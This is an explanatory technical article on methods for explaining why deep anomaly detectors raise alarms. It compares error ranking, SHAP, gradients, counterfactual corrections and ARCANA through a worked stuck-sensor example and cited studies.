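# Explaining the alarms of deep anomaly detectors: feature attributions, extracted rules and their faithfulness

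## How a deep anomaly detector raises an alarm, and what there is to explain

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not fit an established pattern of normal behaviour. Banks use it to catch unusual card payments, security teams to find intruders on a network, and plant engineers to notice when a pump or sensor starts to malfunction. The detector is a model that has learned from normal data and gives every new input an anomaly score. When the score exceeds a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The operator is the person who has to respond, such as a security analyst or the engineer on shift.

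Many current detectors are deep neural networks, which can handle inputs with hundreds of features (a feature is one input variable, such as a sensor value or the mean packet size of a connection). Han, Wang and colleagues complained in *DeepAID* (2021) that a deep detector returns only "abnormal" or "normal", whereas a traditional rule-based system writes its reasons into the alert log. A research field has grown up to supply the missing reasons, but when Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen reviewed papers from 1998 to 2022 for *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2022), they found no consensus on what makes an explanation technique good. The difficulty is partly due to how detectors learn.

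### Learning from normal data alone

It is hard to build a detector by training a classifier to tell normal behaviour from abnormal, because abnormal examples are scarce. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available seldom represent everything that can go wrong. Machines fail rarely, and nobody wants to break them to collect training data. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) report in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that attack data are also rare, and hard to generalise from, for industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run water works and chemical plants.

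So designers train a model on normal data only and treat whatever departs from it as suspect. Security researchers call this "zero-positive" learning, and they like it because a detector that was never fitted to known attacks has a better chance of detecting unknown ones.

Ruff and colleagues note that data confidently certified as normal are rare in practice. Engineers usually take the logs they have and assume that most of them are clean. If a bearing was already wearing out when the logs were recorded, the detector learns the wear as part of normal behaviour. Normal behaviour also changes over time, so a detector trained on last year's network traffic may flag this year's ordinary traffic.

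### Autoencoders, predictors and one-class networks

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The encoder squeezes the input into a shorter code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both so that, over the normal data, the squared difference between the input x and its rebuilt version x̂ is as small as possible. If the code were as long as the input, the network could simply copy and would learn nothing. A short code leaves no room for copying, so the network has to exploit regularities in the data, for instance that two temperatures always rise together. An input that breaks those regularities comes back distorted. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, one squared difference per feature, added up:

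s(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that Han and colleagues used as a test case, computes more than 100 statistics for each packet and passes them to a group of autoencoders.

For time-series readings, designers often prefer a next-step predictor. Fung and colleagues trained several on data from two water systems in Singapore and a simulated chemical process. Each network receives the last 50 time steps of every sensor and actuator (a valve, pump or other part that carries out commands) and predicts the next value of each. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the predicted and reported values, averaged over all features. Log messages have no numerical difference to square, so DeepLog, a detector for system logs, uses the probability that its network gave to the message that actually came, and treats a low probability as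 anomalous.

When a detector works by prediction, a large gap between the predicted and actual values can mean either that the newest value is wrong or that something odd in the preceding window spoiled the prediction. Han and colleagues had to add a separate test to tell these cases apart.

A one-class network maps each input to a point in an internal space, rather than reconstructing the input or predicting values. Training pulls the points of normal inputs towards a centre c. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) scores an input by the squared distance of its point φ(x) from that centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². Designers have to prevent the network from mapping every input to the centre. The score is hard to explain because it cannot be split into one term per sensor, as an autoencoder's can, and the axes of the internal space do not correspond to anything in the plant.

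### From score to alarm

Each of these scores needs a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A common method is to hold back part of the normal data, run the trained detector over it, and set the threshold at a high percentile of the resulting errors. Fung and colleagues did this for their neural networks, holding back a fifth of the normal data and using the 99.95th percentile, so about one normal time step in 2,000 exceeds the threshold. For a plant that logs one reading a second, that would be about 43 time steps a day, though many of them would probably fall in the same few episodes. For two simpler statistical detectors, they used the 99.5th percentile because those detectors caught very few anomalies at the stricter setting.

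Lowering the threshold on the anomaly score means fewer missed anomalies but more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. No practical threshold eliminates false alarms. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li et al., 2023) builds this into its formal definition of a detector, which estimates how probable an input is under normal conditions and flags it when that probability falls below a threshold. Because the threshold is greater than zero, some normal inputs are inevitably flagged. If an operator asks what caused one of these false alarms, there is no real anomaly for an explanation to identify.

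### A stuck sensor

Suppose three sensors monitor a machine, and in normal operation their readings equal the load times (0.8, 0.48, 0.36). These numbers are invented for illustration. The detector is an autoencoder with a single linear unit in the middle, which stands in for a deep one. Ruff and colleagues point out that a linear autoencoder learns the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the directions along which data vary most. Here there is one such direction, (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), and its length is 1, since 0.64 + 0.2304 + 0.1296 = 1. The autoencoder reconstructs a reading by projecting it onto that direction.

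At load 10 the sensors should read (8, 4.8, 3.6), but sensor 1 is stuck at 3. The encoder multiplies each reading by its proportion and adds the results, which gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.48 × 4.8 + 0.36 × 3.6 = 6. A healthy machine at load 6 would give the same code, so the decoder returns the readings for load 6.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading at load 10 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.6 | |
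| Actual reading | 3 | 4.8 | 3.6 | |
| Rebuilt reading | 4.8 | 2.88 | 2.16 | |
| Squared error | 3.24 | 3.69 | 2.07 | 9 |

The score is 9. Suppose the errors on normal validation data put the threshold at 4; the alarm goes off.

Sensor 2 has the largest of the three errors, although it is working correctly. The stuck reading lowered the code from 10 to 6, which lowered all three rebuilt values, so the readings from the two healthy sensors now look too high.

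The alarm also comes late. When only sensor 1 is wrong, by an amount d, the score is 0.36 × d², which passes 4 only once d exceeds about 3.3. With the sensor stuck at 3, that happens when the load rises above roughly 7.9. At lower loads the fault may well be present, but the detector raises no alarm.

Some anomalies raise no alarm, however large they are. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs any point in the subspace it has learned, however far the point is from the training data. If the machine never ran above load 12 during training, readings of (80, 48, 36) would still score zero. Non-linear autoencoders can fail in the same way, as their experiments on tabular data and real images showed. Methods that explain alarms cannot help with these anomalies, because there is no alarm to explain.

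### One alarm or the whole detector

An explanation can be local, accounting for one flagged input, or global, accounting for how the detector makes decisions in general. Both *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) and *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) make this distinction.

For the stuck sensor, the row of squared errors would serve as a local explanation. The global explanation is that the detector alarms whenever the readings lie more than 2 units from the line of normal proportions (the threshold of 4 is a squared distance). With this rule, a reader can work out how the detector will respond to any readings, including new ones. The rule also shows the blind spot that Bouman and Heskes describe, which a list of errors for a single alarm would not.

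A deep detector has no such one-sentence form, so global explanations of it are usually approximations. Most rely on a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model built to imitate the detector.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Many well-known explanation methods were developed for classifiers. When a network labels an image "cat", there are other classes to compare with, a probability for each class, and labelled examples of every class, all of which an anomaly detector lacks.

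Han and colleagues argue that a detector trained only on normal data has learned nothing about anomalies, so it makes little sense to ask why it classified an input as anomalous. One can ask why the input does not pass as normal, which means explaining a deviation rather than a classification. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) had made a more technical version of this point in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*. Relevance scores devised for classifiers typically used the probability of a class given the input, which an anomaly detector does not supply.

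The lack of labelled attacks causes the most trouble when the explanation is itself a trained model. A decision tree that imitates a classifier learns the classifier's boundary from examples on both sides of it, but with normal data alone, nearly all the examples lie on one side. Li and colleagues, in their work on rule extraction, add that there was no suitable readable model that could learn without labels, and that simplifying a detector tends to reduce its accuracy. As some evidence to the contrary, *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* describes a predictive-maintenance system whose explanations work much like those of a two-class classifier, but that system used logistic regression, which needs labels for both classes, so it hardly helps where labels are missing.

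LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its contribution. They are designed for models with a single output, but a next-step predictor has one for every sensor and actuator. Fung and colleagues worked around this by picking the feature with the highest error and explaining that output alone. In the stuck-sensor example, they would pick sensor 2. The total error can also be treated as the single output, as they did with methods based on the network's gradients, so the mismatch seems to be a minor problem.

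*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls LIME, Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP) and integrated gradients, another standard attribution method, "deviation-agnostic" because they ignore the gap between the model's prediction and the observed value. One of the paper's cases is a model that predicts a building's energy use from measurements such as outdoor temperature and humidity. Suppose it predicts 100 units and the meter shows 160. All three methods describe how the model behaves around its prediction of 100, so they would give the same answer if the meter had shown 100 and nothing were wrong. Subtracting the meter reading from the prediction beforehand does not help, because subtracting a fixed number does not change how the function responds to temperature.

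The objection is weaker for an autoencoder because its inputs are also its reconstruction targets, so the squared error changes with them. The objection does apply to a next-step predictor whenever someone explains the prediction instead of the error.

### What "why did it alarm?" asks

The question of why a detector raised an alarm combines three others. The first is what in the detector's computation pushed the score over the threshold. The second is what broke in the monitored system, or who tampered with which part of it. The third is what the operator should do next, which depends on facts outside any model, such as whether the machine can run safely on two sensors until the morning.

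For the stuck sensor, the first two answers differ, and both are correct. The detector raised an alarm because the readings fell out of proportion, with errors of 3.24, 3.69 and 2.07, but the faulty component is sensor 1. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the detector computes. Cause localisation means correctly naming the component that was faulty or manipulated. The statement "sensor 2 has the largest error" is faithful, but an engineer who relied on it to find the fault would check the wrong sensor.

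Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, describe a real building's air-supply unit whose temperature sensor failed intermittently. The fault showed up in the data as an airflow well above its set level.

An alarm can come well after the manipulation that caused it. In one attack in the data from one of the Singapore water plants, the attacker raised the value of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16. Fung and colleagues found that the error on this sensor was too small by itself to trigger one of their detectors. The false value made a reverse-osmosis sequence shut down, the total error grew as the plant responded, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds after the manipulation. By then, a faithful explanation of the score could consist largely of the attack's knock-on effects.

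What a detector flags may also differ from what its users consider an anomaly. The survey by Li and colleagues gives the example of a bank that wants to stop fraud. Its detector catches unusually large payments and payments from new places, which are only one kind of fraud. The explanation method then reports that a payment was flagged because it was made at midnight. If the hour did not affect the score, the explanation is unfaithful. The mismatch between fraud and what the detector catches lies in the detector, so a faithful explanation may reveal it but will not fix it.

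An explanation can also ignore the detector and describe only how the flagged reading differs from normal data, which Li and colleagues distinguish as explaining the data. An engineer who knows that the load is 10 can see from the readings alone that sensor 1 is wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues object to this approach when the aim is to explain why a particular detector raised an alarm. They accept that if the detector flags a real threat for irrelevant reasons, the explanation will put irrelevant features first. Such an explanation is useless to an analyst with a queue of alarms, but it may be very useful to the person who maintains the detector.

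Researchers have worked from four views of what makes a good explanation. Attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the score, so that the operator knows where to look first. Comparison sets the flagged reading beside a similar one that the detector would pass, and offers the difference as the reason. Han and colleagues search for such a reference, and *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) takes the same general approach. Rule extraction rewrites the whole detector as limits on features, such as "mean packet size above 101 and duration above 12", which people can read and check. These three are post-hoc explanations, produced after training. The fourth view is that the detector should be built so that people can read it from the start, which *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) classes as intrinsic interpretability.

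## Naming the features behind an alarm

An operator can sort the features of a flagged input by their attributions and start with the highest. Fung and colleagues point out that each feature in an industrial control system belongs to a physical part, so a plant engineer can use the list directly as a set of places to inspect. The statistics that network detectors use need more interpretation. The list is useful even if it is imperfect, because an engineer who finds the faulty sensor in third place out of a hundred still avoids most of the search.

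A short list of features often seems to be enough to explain an alarm. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on 15,000 warranty claims from a large car manufacturer, each with 1,000 features. They gave the company's experts the 114 most anomalous claims. In more than 85% of these, the first one to three features explained why the claim was anomalous. The study had no group working without the list, so it is hard to tell how much time the list saved.

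Many attribution methods also need only the ability to query the detector. Idé and Abe describe building-management systems assembled from several vendors' proprietary parts, whose owners may not know how the prediction model works or what data it was trained on. The owners can still give the model altered inputs and observe its output.

### Ranking by reconstruction error

Sorting the squared errors is the least computationally demanding way to list the features behind an alarm, because an autoencoder or next-step predictor has already computed them for its score.

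For the stuck sensor, this ranks healthy sensor 2 (3.69) above sensor 1 (3.24). The code is 4 too low, so sensor 2's rebuilt value drops by 0.48 × 4 = 1.92, all of which counts as error. Sensor 1's rebuilt value drops by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, but its reading is also 5 too low, so the error is only 5 − 3.2 = 1.8.

Errors spread like this in any model that rebuilds each feature from the others, but they do not always make the ranking wrong. The ranking is wrong when sensor 1 sticks because that sensor has the most influence on the code. If sensor 2 or sensor 3 had stuck instead, its own error would have been the largest.

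Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, measured how often the ranking fails, using the same kind of linear model as in the example. The data were specifications of cars sold in 2004, with 11 features such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one value in a car's record with the highest value of that feature in the test set. The altered feature had the largest error in 31.6% of trials and was among the top three in 60.5%. Shapley values did better on the same trials, at 48.4% and 80.1%. Some cars were already near the maximum, so some of the changes must have been small, and a perfect score was probably impossible. Raw-error ranking also has a mixed record on real attacks.

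### Local linear models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the model as a black box. As *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) describes it, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs each through the model, and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression approximates the model only near that input, and its coefficients are the attributions.

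Guo and colleagues argue that two of LIME's assumptions fail on security data. LIME assumes that a straight line can approximate the decision boundary near the input, but a deep network's boundary can bend too sharply there for a line to fit well. LIME also assumes that features are independent, but each byte in a program depends on its neighbours. LEMNA, the method Guo and colleagues propose, replaces the single regression with a mixture of several, which together can follow a curve. It also adds a penalty called the fused lasso, which pushes neighbouring features towards similar coefficients so that the explanation includes them as a group.

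LEMNA was built for classifiers and tested on one that spots malicious PDF files and another that finds where functions begin in compiled code. Its penalty pushes adjacent features toward similar weights, which suits bytes because neighboring bytes are related. The penalty may help less with a table of plant sensors, where adjacent columns may be unrelated.

Fung and colleagues' workaround for detectors with many outputs, explaining only the one with the highest error, has an odd result in the example. That output is sensor 2's rebuilt value, which is 0.48 times the code:

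x̂₂ = 0.384 x₁ + 0.2304 x₂ + 0.1728 x₃

Sensor 1 has the largest coefficient, which is the right answer. But a linear autoencoder has the same coefficients for every input, so sensor 1 would also have the largest if sensor 3 were stuck or nothing were wrong. This is an extreme case of the problem Idé and Abe find in "deviation-agnostic" methods. In a deep network the coefficients change from input to input, so the problem is less extreme.

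The alternative is to fit the linear model to the anomaly score, which already combines all the outputs. *ACE* (Zhang et al., 2019) does this, giving more weight to the altered copies closest to the flagged input. It then pushes negative contributions to about zero and keeps the positive ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on insider-threat records, network traffic logs and Android malware, and in one case it led them to network scanning that had been overlooked. But dropping negative contributions could remove the feature responsible for the alarm. In the example, raising sensor 1 would lower the score, so its contribution is negative, and on the raw readings the method would probably discard the one sensor that is broken.

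### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one added. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the anomaly score. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S keep their flagged values and the others count as absent. If N is the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

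φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S ⊆ N that leaves out i

The last bracket is what feature i adds to the score when it joins S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average amount that feature i adds over all these orderings.

*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive: the values add up to the total being divided, features that contribute equally get equal values, and a feature that contributes nothing gets zero.

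A detector cannot run with a feature missing, so explanation methods commonly fill in absent values from a baseline, which is a normal input. For the stuck sensor, the table gives the score of every coalition under two baselines: all zeros, which are the healthy machine's readings at load 0, and the correct readings at load 10.

| Sensors at their flagged values | Score, others at 0 | Score, others at (8, 4.8, 3.6) |
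|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 9 |
| 2 | 17.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.28 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 9.91 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 8.30 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 23.04 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 |

With the all-zero baseline, the three sensors can join in six orders. Sensor 1 comes first in two of them and adds 3.24 each time. In one order it comes second, after sensor 2, and changes the score by 9.91 − 17.73 = −7.82. In another it comes second, after sensor 3, and changes the score by 8.30 − 11.28 = −2.98. In the remaining two it comes last, and the score falls by 14.04, from 23.04 to 9. Its average change over the six orders is −5.40. The same calculation gives 9.22 for sensor 2 and 5.18 for sensor 3, and the three values add up to 9.

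By this account, the healthy sensors caused the alarm and the broken one lowered the score. The arithmetic is correct. Compared with a machine on which everything reads zero, the flagged reading is strange because sensors 2 and 3 show 4.8 and 3.6, and a value of 3 on sensor 1 fits them better than 0 would. With the load-10 baseline, the score is 9 whenever sensor 1 has its flagged value and 0 otherwise, so the attributions are 9, 0 and 0.

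The number of coalitions grows from 8 for three features to about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so practical tools use only a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, a popular one, combines LIME's local regression with Shapley weights. With the sampling rule that Takeishi and Kawahara used, it would sample 2,248 coalitions per alarm for a detector with 100 features.

Antwarg and colleagues adapted kernel SHAP to autoencoders. Their method first selects the features with the largest reconstruction errors, enough to cover a set portion of the total error, and then computes which other features pushed each reconstructed value away from the true one. In one of their examples, a healthy 30-year-old is prescribed a large amount of painkillers. The drug amount has a high error, which is all that a list of raw errors would show. The method also shows that the patient's age, lack of illness and a previous prescription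 five days earlier pushed the reconstructed amount down, while a recent car accident pushed it up.

With the load-10 baseline, this approach works well for the stuck sensor. Sensor 2 has the largest error because its rebuilt value fell from 4.8 to 2.88, and sensor 1 accounts for the whole drop (0.384 × −5 = −1.92). With the all-zero baseline, the approach doesn't identify any sensor as the cause, because every sensor pushes the rebuilt value up from 0 towards 4.8.

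Antwarg and colleagues also tried adding a final layer to the autoencoder that sums the errors, so that kernel SHAP had a single output to explain. In most cases, the top features were those with the highest raw errors. Takeishi likewise found correlations between 0.76 and 0.98 between raw errors and Shapley values on ten public datasets. Computing Shapley values will therefore often not change the list of top features much.

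### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone with access to the detector's internals can use its gradients instead. A saliency map gives the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input. For these detectors, the overall error takes the place of the output.

In the example, the derivative of the score with respect to reading i is 2(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), which gives −3.6, 3.84 and 2.88. Their absolute values rank the sensors in the same order as the raw errors do, with sensor 2 again first.

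Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, note that a gradient describes how the anomaly score changes, not how high it is. When the score is simply the distance from a normal example, the gradient is no larger for an extreme anomaly than for a mild one. The score can also reach a local peak halfway between two clusters of normal data, where the gradient is zero and therefore attributes the alarm to no feature.

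Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients of the score s along a straight line from a baseline x⁰ to the flagged input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference in score between the two ends of the line. For the stuck sensor, they equal the Shapley values under both baselines because this score is quadratic. The values are −5.40, 9.22 and 5.18 with zeros as the baseline, and 9, 0 and 0 with the load-10 readings. For a deep network, the two methods will usually give different results. Fung and colleagues tried integrated gradients and two other refinements on their control-system detectors, and none beat the plain saliency map.

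### Passing a one-class score back to the inputs

A one-class model has no per-feature errors to sort. Kauffmann and colleagues developed a method for the one-class support vector machine, an older relative of Deep SVDD. This model keeps a small set of training examples, the support vectors, and computes a weighted sum g(x) of the new input's similarity to each. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, sends the score backwards through the model one layer at a time:

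1. Turn similarity into a measure of outlierness, for instance o(x) = −log g(x). Similarity flattens out near zero for distant inputs, whereas o(x) keeps growing.
2. Rewrite o(x) as a network of two layers. The first computes a distance from x to each support vector, and the second takes a soft minimum of those distances. An input is therefore an outlier only if it is far from all of the support vectors.
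3. Divide o(x) among the support vectors. The nearest ones get almost all of it.
4. Divide each support vector's share among the features, in proportion to the squared difference between x and that support vector on each feature, and add up the results.

One test with a known answer used models trained on pictures with a handwritten digit in the left half and nothing in the right. When a stray digit was added to the right half, the method reliably attributed the anomaly to that half. When both halves were wrong, it attributed the anomaly to both, while a simpler Gaussian model attributed little of it to the left half.

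Nobody has to choose a baseline here, but the support vectors act as one. Suppose they are healthy readings of the example machine at many loads. The one nearest to (3, 4.8, 3.6) is (4.8, 2.88, 2.16), the reading at load 6. The squared differences between the two are 3.24, 3.69 and 2.07. These are the same as the raw errors, and sensor 2 again has the largest.

Deep one-class networks are harder to explain than support vector machines. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still lists limited interpretability as one of the three main problems of Deep SVDD.

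### Forty-one alerts in an options market

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when a detector has few features. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, August 2026) uses a detector with only three to look for manipulation of options on BANKNIFTY, an Indian stock index. India's securities regulator had listed 18 days on which, it alleged, a trading firm moved the index to profit from large options positions. On most of those days the index rose sharply within minutes and then fell back. The regulator's order is interim, and the firm contests it.

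The autoencoder takes an option's price, its implied volatility (the size of the price swings that traders seem to expect) and its Delta velocity. Delta measures how strongly the option's price responds to the index, and Delta velocity is how fast Delta changes from minute to minute. Chen and Hybinette trained the model on 2022 data, set its alert threshold on 2023 data and tested it on the 209 trading days of 2024. It raised alerts on 41 days, including all 10 that the regulator had identified in that year. The other 31 are unconfirmed.

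For each alert day they explained 64 rows of data, computing all 8 coalitions for every row. They measured the attributions relative to the detector's average error on a background sample, also of 64 rows. Option price received 40.5% of the attribution, implied volatility 39.0% and Delta velocity 20.5%. The detector relied least on Delta velocity, the feature they had designed to expose the manipulation.

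The unconfirmed alerts had nearly the same mix of attributions as the identified days, with an average cosine similarity of 0.989 (1 means identical proportions). Chen and Hybinette consider this consistent with an incomplete list of manipulated days. The regulator had examined only the 30 most profitable days minute by minute, so it could have missed manipulation that earned less. They also caution that the shared profile could describe extreme days in general.

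That caution matters more than the 0.989, because cosine similarity tends to be high when it compares three shares that cannot be negative. A day on which all three features contributed equally would score about 0.96 against the average profile. All the days in the comparison had also set off the same detector. Chen and Hybinette compared the identified days with equally volatile days that raised no alert, but only on Delta velocity, not on attributions. The two unconfirmed alerts with the highest scores fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, when the market was reacting to the results of India's general election.

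### The trouble with baselines

Zeros and the load-10 readings are both normal for the example machine, but using them as baselines puts different sensors first. Many people use the mean of the training data, but then the ranking depends on the machine's average load. If that load was 5, the mean is (4, 2.4, 1.8) and the Shapley values are 1.80, 4.61 and 2.59, so sensor 2 ranks first. Sensor 1 ranks first only if the baseline load is above about 6.2. Even raw error has an implicit baseline, the rebuilt reading, which gives Shapley values of 3.24, 3.69 and 2.07.

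Idé and Abe consider this dependence on arbitrary points a fundamental limitation of LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They note that real data often cluster around several typical values, so there may be no clear default to compare with.

Kernel SHAP depends on a baseline, although Fung and colleagues list SHAP as needing none. It fills in absent features from a background sample, and the choice of sample can affect the explanation. When Antwarg and colleagues explained 5,000 artificial anomalies whose causes they knew, seven of the explanations missed a feature, and a larger background sample fixed all seven.

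Takeishi and Kawahara's experiments suggest that the effect can be much bigger than that. They altered one feature at a time in records from six public datasets and measured how high each method ranked the altered feature. A method would score 1 if it always ranked that feature first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. For the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, kernel SHAP averaged 0.43 across the datasets with cluster centres of the training data as baselines, and 0.66 with the normal examples nearest to the flagged input.

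They answer the objection by letting the flagged input determine its own baseline. They set the absent features to whatever nearby values make the anomaly score lowest, so v(S) is the part of the score that adjusting the other features cannot remove. In the example, any single sensor reading is normal at some load, so each sensor alone scores 0. Sensors 2 and 3 agree on load 10, so together they also score 0. The lowest possible score is 6.62 for sensors 1 and 2, and 4.21 for sensors 1 and 3. If the search for these values is unrestricted, the Shapley values for sensors 1, 2 and 3 are 4.80, 2.70 and 1.50. The method therefore ranks the stuck sensor, sensor 1, first without requiring anyone to know the load.

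However, the healthy sensors still receive nearly half of the score, and the method works only because there are two of them and their readings agree. If the machine had just two sensors and one stuck, each would receive exactly half of the score. The gain in the experiments also depended on the detector. For a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical detector that scores inputs by their probability, the method averaged about 0.78, against 0.5 for scoring each feature separately. For the variational autoencoder, it only matched raw error, at about 0.72. Takeishi and Kawahara think the simple ranking did well because they had altered the features independently of the rest of the data.

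One can also defend the baseline as part of the question. Antwarg and colleagues observe that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else. An engineer who knows that the machine is at load 10 wants to know why its readings differ from those of a healthy machine at load 10, and 9, 0 and 0 is the right answer to that question. This defence works only if the explanation states its baseline and the baseline suits the alarm, so some researchers search for a suitable normal reading before making the comparison.

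## Comparing the flagged reading with a normal one

An anomaly is a departure from normal, so it seems natural to explain an alarm by the smallest change that would make the flagged reading pass as normal. This is usually called a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a reading that did not occur.

There is a strong case for explaining an alarm with a counterfactual. An attribution points an engineer to sensor 1. A counterfactual also gives the direction and size of the problem in the sensor's own units, for instance that sensor 1 reads 3 and would have to read at least 4.67 to count as normal. Anyone can check this by running the detector on the changed reading. Features that need no change are left out of the explanation, so an operator with a hundred sensors may only have to read about two. The search for the counterfactual also produces a baseline, so nobody has to choose one.

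### The best change to a single sensor

Process engineers had a version of this idea before deep detectors became common. They were already ranking sensors by squared error, in charts called contribution plots. Alcala and Qin (2009), in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, proposed an alternative for models based on principal component analysis. It takes one sensor at a time, holds the others fixed, and finds the value that makes the anomaly score as low as possible. The amount by which the score falls is that sensor's reconstruction-based contribution:

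RBCᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the fraction of a change in sensor i that shows up in that sensor's own error. In the stuck-sensor example, raising sensor 1 by 1 also raises its rebuilt value by 0.8² = 0.64, so its error changes by only 0.36. Dividing by 0.36 corrects for the part of the change that the autoencoder reproduced.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reading | 3 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
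| Squared error | 3.24 | 3.69 | 2.07 |
| cᵢ | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Best value, others fixed | 8 | 2.31 | 1.95 |
| Fall in score (RBC) | 9.00 | 4.79 | 2.38 |
| Score left | 0 | 4.21 | 6.62 |

The stuck sensor, sensor 1, now ranks first, and the value that lowers the score most is its correct reading of 8. The three contributions add up to more than the original score of 9 because each comes from repairing one sensor on its own. With the threshold at 4, only sensor 1 can clear the alarm alone, by rising from 3 to about 4.67. The best change to sensor 2 lowers the score only to 4.21.

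Alcala and Qin's 2008 conference paper "Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring" proves that when a fault in one sensor accounts for the whole score, no healthy sensor gets a higher reconstruction-based contribution than the faulty one. Contribution plots don't guarantee this, however large the fault. Healthy sensors still get reconstruction-based contributions, though, so engineers can compare the sizes but can't use a fixed limit to decide which sensors are faulty.

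The guarantee no longer holds when the data are noisy and the faults are smaller. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of random size, each in one of six sensors. Among the faults detected using the squared error, their method ranked the right sensor first in 90.9% of cases, against 78.3% for contribution plots. The gap narrowed to 97.9% against 95.3% when they based both methods on a score that also counts unusual movement along the normal directions.

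*Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Process Monitoring with Kernel Principal Component Analysis* extends the method to a non-linear model. For a deep autoencoder, cᵢ varies from reading to reading, and finding the best change requires a numerical search, which can also change several features at once.

### ARCANA and the price of a correction

An unrestricted search for a normal version of a flagged reading will usually change every feature a little. To avoid this when locating faults in telecommunications networks, Ikeda, Ishibashi and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection and Interpretation using Multimodal Autoencoder and Sparse Optimization*, penalized each change. They assumed that an anomaly involves a small part of the features and that restoring plausible values there will lower the anomaly score. They considered this reasonable for large systems because a fault affects only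 some of the data at first.

ARCANA (anomaly root cause analysis) uses the same principle and runs in standard neural-network software. Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, developed it for turbine maintenance. It looks for a corrected reading x_corr that minimises

(1 − α) · ½ · ‖x_corr − AE(x_corr)‖² + α · ‖x_corr − x‖₁

AE(x_corr) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the corrected reading, so the first term is small when the corrected reading looks normal. The second term sums the absolute values of the changes, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily changes are penalized relative to the remaining error. For the stuck sensor, the exact minimum moves with α as follows.

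| α | Change to sensor 1 | Change to sensor 2 | Change to sensor 3 | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4.26 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | +2.02 | −0.19 | 0 | 2.79 |
| 0.64 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | 8.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

With a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.5, ARCANA puts nearly all of the correction on the broken sensor. At 0.64 it corrects only sensor 2, which is healthy. The penalty is then so high that only a slight change is worthwhile, and ARCANA changes the sensor with the steepest score gradient, which is sensor 2. At 0.8 the penalty outweighs the benefit of any change, so ARCANA makes none.

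The effect of α also depends on the units, because the first term grows with the square of the error and the second only in proportion to the change. If the plant recorded the same readings in tenths of a unit, α = 0.8 would raise sensor 1 to the equivalent of about 6.8. Putting all the features on a common scale before training, as Roelofs and colleagues did, makes it easier to reuse a value of α on another machine. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) used 0.8 on scaled data, averaged the absolute corrections over the whole anomaly, and gave operators the three features with the largest averages.

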